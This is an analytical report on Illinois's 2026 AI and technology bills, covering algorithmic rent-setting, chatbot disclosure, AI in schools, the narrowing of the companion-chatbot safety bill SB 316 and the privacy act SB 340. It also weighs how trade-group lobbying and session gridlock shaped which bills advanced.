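SB 343, from Senator Graciela Guzmán of Chicago, would have amended the Illinois Antitrust Act to stop competing landlords from coordinating rents through shared software. The text that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, describes the practice as a service collecting information such as occupancy rates from two or more landlords, then using it to recommend rents or lease terms to a landlord.

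The debate centered on the software company RealPage. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Guzmán supports renters by cracking down on landlords and AI corporations* says RealPage's algorithm influences about 100,000 apartments in Chicago, roughly a third of the city's multifamily rental units, and that its recommendations can raise rents 5 to 10 percent above the market.

The main recorded opponent was Illinois Realtors, a real estate group. Its *May 15, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026) said the bill's language came from RealPage and shifted liability onto the landlords who use such software. The objection has some force, because a small landlord may not know what a rental program's algorithm is doing. If the Realtors were right about the source, RealPage helped write a rule against its own kind of product and left its customers exposed to liability. But the group opposed the bill, so it had a reason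 to make the bill's origins look bad.

The Realtors first tried to get the sponsor to remove the liability for users from SB 343, and planned to defeat the bill in the House if it got there. After the Senate vote, they made the same request of the House sponsor, Maurice West, according to their *May 22, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026). FastDemocracy's *SB 343* shows that the bill reached the House Executive Committee but lists no vote there. In their *June 12, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026), the Realtors counted it among more than 100 "harmful bills" they had defeated that session.

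They may well deserve some credit for stopping SB 343, since they had announced their plan in advance and the bill had passed the Senate narrowly. But the same report describes gridlock that stalled many major proposals, including the governor's housing plan, which the Realtors wanted. Because of that gridlock, a group that counts every stalled bill it disliked as a victory will overstate its influence.

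### Customer service bots and schools

Senator Rachel Ventura's SB 317 would require companies to tell consumers at the start of a chat that they are dealing with an automated system. Capitol City Now's *Proposals could bring AI out of ‘the wild, wild West’* (2026) described this as a rule for phone conversations, but the Senate Democrats' summary refers to a "chat interface". The attorney general would enforce the bill, and consumers could sue if a violation caused them damages. Ventura said the bill would also protect businesses from liability for outside systems they don't control. NetChoice objected to the right to sue.

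The two school bills drew less attention from the technology industry. SB 415, from Senator Karina Villa of West Chicago, would let school districts use biometric data only for legitimate instructional purposes, which would restrict facial recognition on school cameras. Students in her district had worried about cameras capturing their data. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he would put school security ahead of an individual visitor's privacy, but the committee's Republicans voted for the bill. Villa promised an amendment to address existing contracts and whether the rules would cover visitors.

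Senator Robert Martwick's SB 416 would ban teachers from using AI to assign grades. It would also require school boards to adopt a policy requiring board approval for any other use of AI with students or their work. That could be a heavy burden for a board that meets once a month, since a teacher might want to try a new reading program before the next meeting. The duties in both bills fall on schools, and the senators announced no penalties for breaking them. Schweikert reported no testimony from technology companies against either bill.

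### How SB 316 became narrower

Senator Laura Ellman's SB 316 would require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal users, refer them to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The chatbot would have to disclose that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

Ellman filed the first version on May 11. Ten days later, the Senate passed a revised version, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, which imposes much the same duties on fewer products.

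| Subject | Version of May 11 | Version the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | A system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | A product designed to simulate a relationship, which remembers users, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a personal dialogue |
| Bots for business use | Exempt if business is their only use | Exempt if companies primarily design and market them for business use |
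| Other exemptions | Video games, smart speakers, some school tools | Also films, television, theme parks and cars |
| App stores, operating systems and search engines | No exemption | Exempt if they only provide access to another company's companion |
| Content to keep from minors | Sexually explicit content | Material "harmful to minors" under the criminal code |
| Age of users | Operator must use everything it knows to determine who is a minor | Operator's knowledge may come from the same information |
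| Published details of the crisis protocol | Details of the protocol | A general description that would not help users get around it |
| Lawsuits for actual damages | Yes | Yes |
| Other legal claims | Preserved | Preserved, with product liability named |

The new definition is the most important change. Suppose a 16-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework, then starts confiding in it every night. It remembers him and answers warmly, but never asks about his feelings unless he brings them up. Under the May 11 version, the chatbot would probably count as a companion, because it can meet his social needs and keep up a relationship. Under the Senate's version, its operator could argue that the chatbot wasn't designed to simulate a relationship and asks no unprompted emotional questions. If a court agreed, the operator would have no duty under SB 316 to notice that he was suicidal.

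The Senate's version may also fail to cover chatbots that exist only as apps. It defines a companion as a "product", and a product as "any tangible object or goods distributed in commerce", along with any service provided in connection with it. An app is not tangible, so its operator could argue that the bill doesn't apply. The senators can't have intended to exclude apps, and a court might read "goods" broadly enough to include software, but a company sued over a suicide would have a strong reason to make the argument.

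The new exemptions look like requests from entertainment companies, carmakers and app store owners. They are also sensible, since a talking theme park character that can't discuss mental health poses little risk. The public record doesn't show who asked for them or for the narrower definition.

Ellman's third amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly dates to May 20, exempts a chatbot from the state's law on AI in therapy if the chatbot complies with SB 316 and provides no therapy. The exemption probably changes little, because a chatbot that provides no therapy is unlikely to violate a therapy law. It would mostly have reassured operators whose products talk to lonely or anxious people.

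NetChoice still opposed the narrower bill. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 316, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, warned the House Executive Committee on May 27 that a productivity app could become an "AI companion" just by learning a user's work preferences. That warning fits the Senate's text poorly, because Bos's summary of the definition leaves out the emotional questions and the bill exempts bots designed and marketed primarily for business productivity.

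Bos also argued that operators would collect more personal data to work out who was a minor. But the bill says it doesn't require them to start collecting any data. An operator that knows less about its users has fewer duties to minors, unless it aims its chatbot at them, so the bill may instead encourage operators to collect less.

Her complaint about enforcement was stronger. The attorney general, any county's state's attorney, and people who suffered actual damages could all sue. Prosecutors in different counties might interpret "reasonable methods" of detecting suicidal thoughts differently, and a company can't easily run a separate chatbot for each county. Lawmakers could have fixed this by giving enforcement to the attorney general alone, without changing what operators had to do.

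The clause on product liability, which Bos called one of the bill's worst features, creates no new claim. The May 11 version already preserved "any other lawful civil" remedy, and the later text only adds product liability as an example. The clause probably worried companies because it would have kept them from arguing that SB 316 replaced such lawsuits.

Connecticut went further than SB 316 that spring. Its new law bars minors from using AI companions, according to Duball and White. New York required online platforms to turn off minors' access to companions by default.

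### The privacy bill that Ventura didn't write

The package's privacy bill, SB 340, came from Senator Laura Murphy of Des Plaines, who had already filed another privacy bill, SB 2875. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 2875* gives that bill the same name as SB 340, the Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act, and describes its coverage in almost the same words. SB 340 therefore probably developed from SB 2875 rather than being a cut-down version of Ventura's bill, SB 3890. Ventura became a co-sponsor of SB 340 on May 13.

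SB 340 kept SB 3890's general aim of giving consumers more control over their data. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0340*, the bill would have let consumers find out whether a company was processing their data, and see, correct and delete it. They could also have opted out of certain uses and, in some circumstances, questioned the result of automated profiling. The bill would have banned the sale of sensitive data even if the consumer hadn't opted out. It covered companies that handled the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or at least 25,000 if the company made more than a quarter of its revenue from selling data.

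The Senate kept all of these rights but removed the right to sue. On May 14, the software trade group BSA had asked Murphy to remove it. BSA's *Concerns with SB 340, the Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026) praised the rest of the bill's structure but said that private lawsuits tend to focus on technical violations. It cited the class actions under the state's biometric privacy law, and said that no other state's comprehensive privacy law lets people sue over privacy violations. Murphy filed three more amendments between May 19 and May 21. In a letter to the House on May 22, the trade group CCIA (2026) called the removal of the right to sue "meaningful progress".

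If a pharmacy's app sold a customer's medical data, the version of the privacy act that the Senate passed would let her complain to the attorney general or her county's state's attorney, but she couldn't sue the company herself for violating the act. Enforcement would depend on how many cases those offices had the staff to pursue.

The timing makes this one of the clearest cases in the package of a bill changing in the way trade groups asked. Murphy may also have wanted Republican votes. The committee had approved her first amendment 9 to 4, on party lines. It approved the second 12 to 1, and Sue Rezin, a Republican, signed on as a chief co-sponsor the same day. The trade groups and the Republicans may have wanted the same thing, and Murphy has not publicly explained which of them persuaded her.

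Another change helped data processors, companies such as cloud providers that handle data on another company's instructions. Under the third amendment to SB 340, a processor working under a binding contract isn't liable for violations by the company that hired it. BSA's members sell such services, but BSA's letter did not ask for the change.

CCIA still opposed the bill. It objected that companies could process data only if this was "strictly necessary" for a product the consumer had requested, while most states require only that it be reasonably necessary. But the clause CCIA quoted refers to sensitive data, so the stricter test probably didn't apply to all the data a company held. CCIA's stronger objection was that the bill and the biometric privacy law defined a sale of data differently. A company could have relied on an exemption in one law and still broken the other.

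SB 340 did not pass the House even after lawmakers removed the right to sue. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz took over as its House sponsor on May 21, and Abdelnasser Rashid replaced her a week later. Two more Republican senators added their names to the bill on May 29. It went back to the Rules Committee two days later.

### The other bills from April

Most of the nearly 50 bills from the April hearings seem to have gone no further under their own numbers, but some of their contents moved into the package. Ellman's SB 3384 had the same title and core duties as SB 316, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384*. The Senate passed SB 316 on May 21, and FastDemocracy's *SB 3384* shows that Ellman's bill went back to the Assignments Committee the next day. Murphy's SB 2875 and the safety bill SB 3312 also had close successors in the package.

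Other bills duplicated one another. Rezin's privacy bill and a separate proposal would both have let people correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3548* and *SB3220*. With SB 2875 and SB 3890, that made at least four privacy bills in one subcommittee. The state needed only one such law, so most of these bills would have stalled regardless of lobbying. The bills on rents also overlapped. Guzmán had filed *SB1996* in 2025, and another senator's SB 3678 addressed the same subject as SB 343.

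"Messaging bills" are harder to identify, since sponsors don't announce that they expect to fail. Senator Sue Rezin had ten bills on the subcommittee's list, and as a member of the minority she can't have expected to pass them all. But they weren't necessarily just messaging, since filing a privacy bill may have helped her become a chief co-sponsor of Murphy's. After the Senate vote, Rezin's *Senate Passes Legislation Focused on AI Transparency and Consumer Protections* praised the package and said that states couldn't wait for Congress.

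Support did not guarantee a vote either. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3262 would have banned certain features in AI companions and required audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3262* (2026). FastDemocracy's *SB 3262* lists "All Senators" as co-sponsors on April 10, the second day of the hearings, but shows no vote. If the entry is correct, all 59 senators supported the bill, which needed only 30 votes to pass. Ellman's narrower SB 316 went forward instead.

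Companies and trade groups are on record opposing a smaller group of the April bills. BSA criticized SB 3890 and the product liability approach of SB 3502. TechNet and CCIA objected to the bills more generally. Anthropic lobbied against SB 3444, the liability shield, so one of the bills that stalled after company opposition was favorable to AI developers.

Many bills would have failed anyway because of the ordinary difficulties of the session. Government Strategies' *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026) blamed a calendar that gave the two chambers little time together, and described a budget that lawmakers were still amending after 2 a.m. on June 1. The seven bills had reached the House only ten days before the session was due to end. The records of SB 318, SB 340 and SB 343, as well as SB 315, show a 66 to 29 House vote on May 25. This was evidently one procedural motion covering many bills,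 not a sign of opposition to any of them.

Industry opposition is also a poor predictor of which bills passed. SB 315 became law over TechNet's objections, while the two school bills apparently stalled without any reported resistance from technology companies. Lobbying may still have decided the outcome of individual bills, particularly SB 343, but a bill's failure to get a vote isn't enough to show that it did.

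The stalled bills can still advance until January 2027, but by November 25 lawmakers had only three days of work left in 2026, according to Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner's *State Week* (2026).
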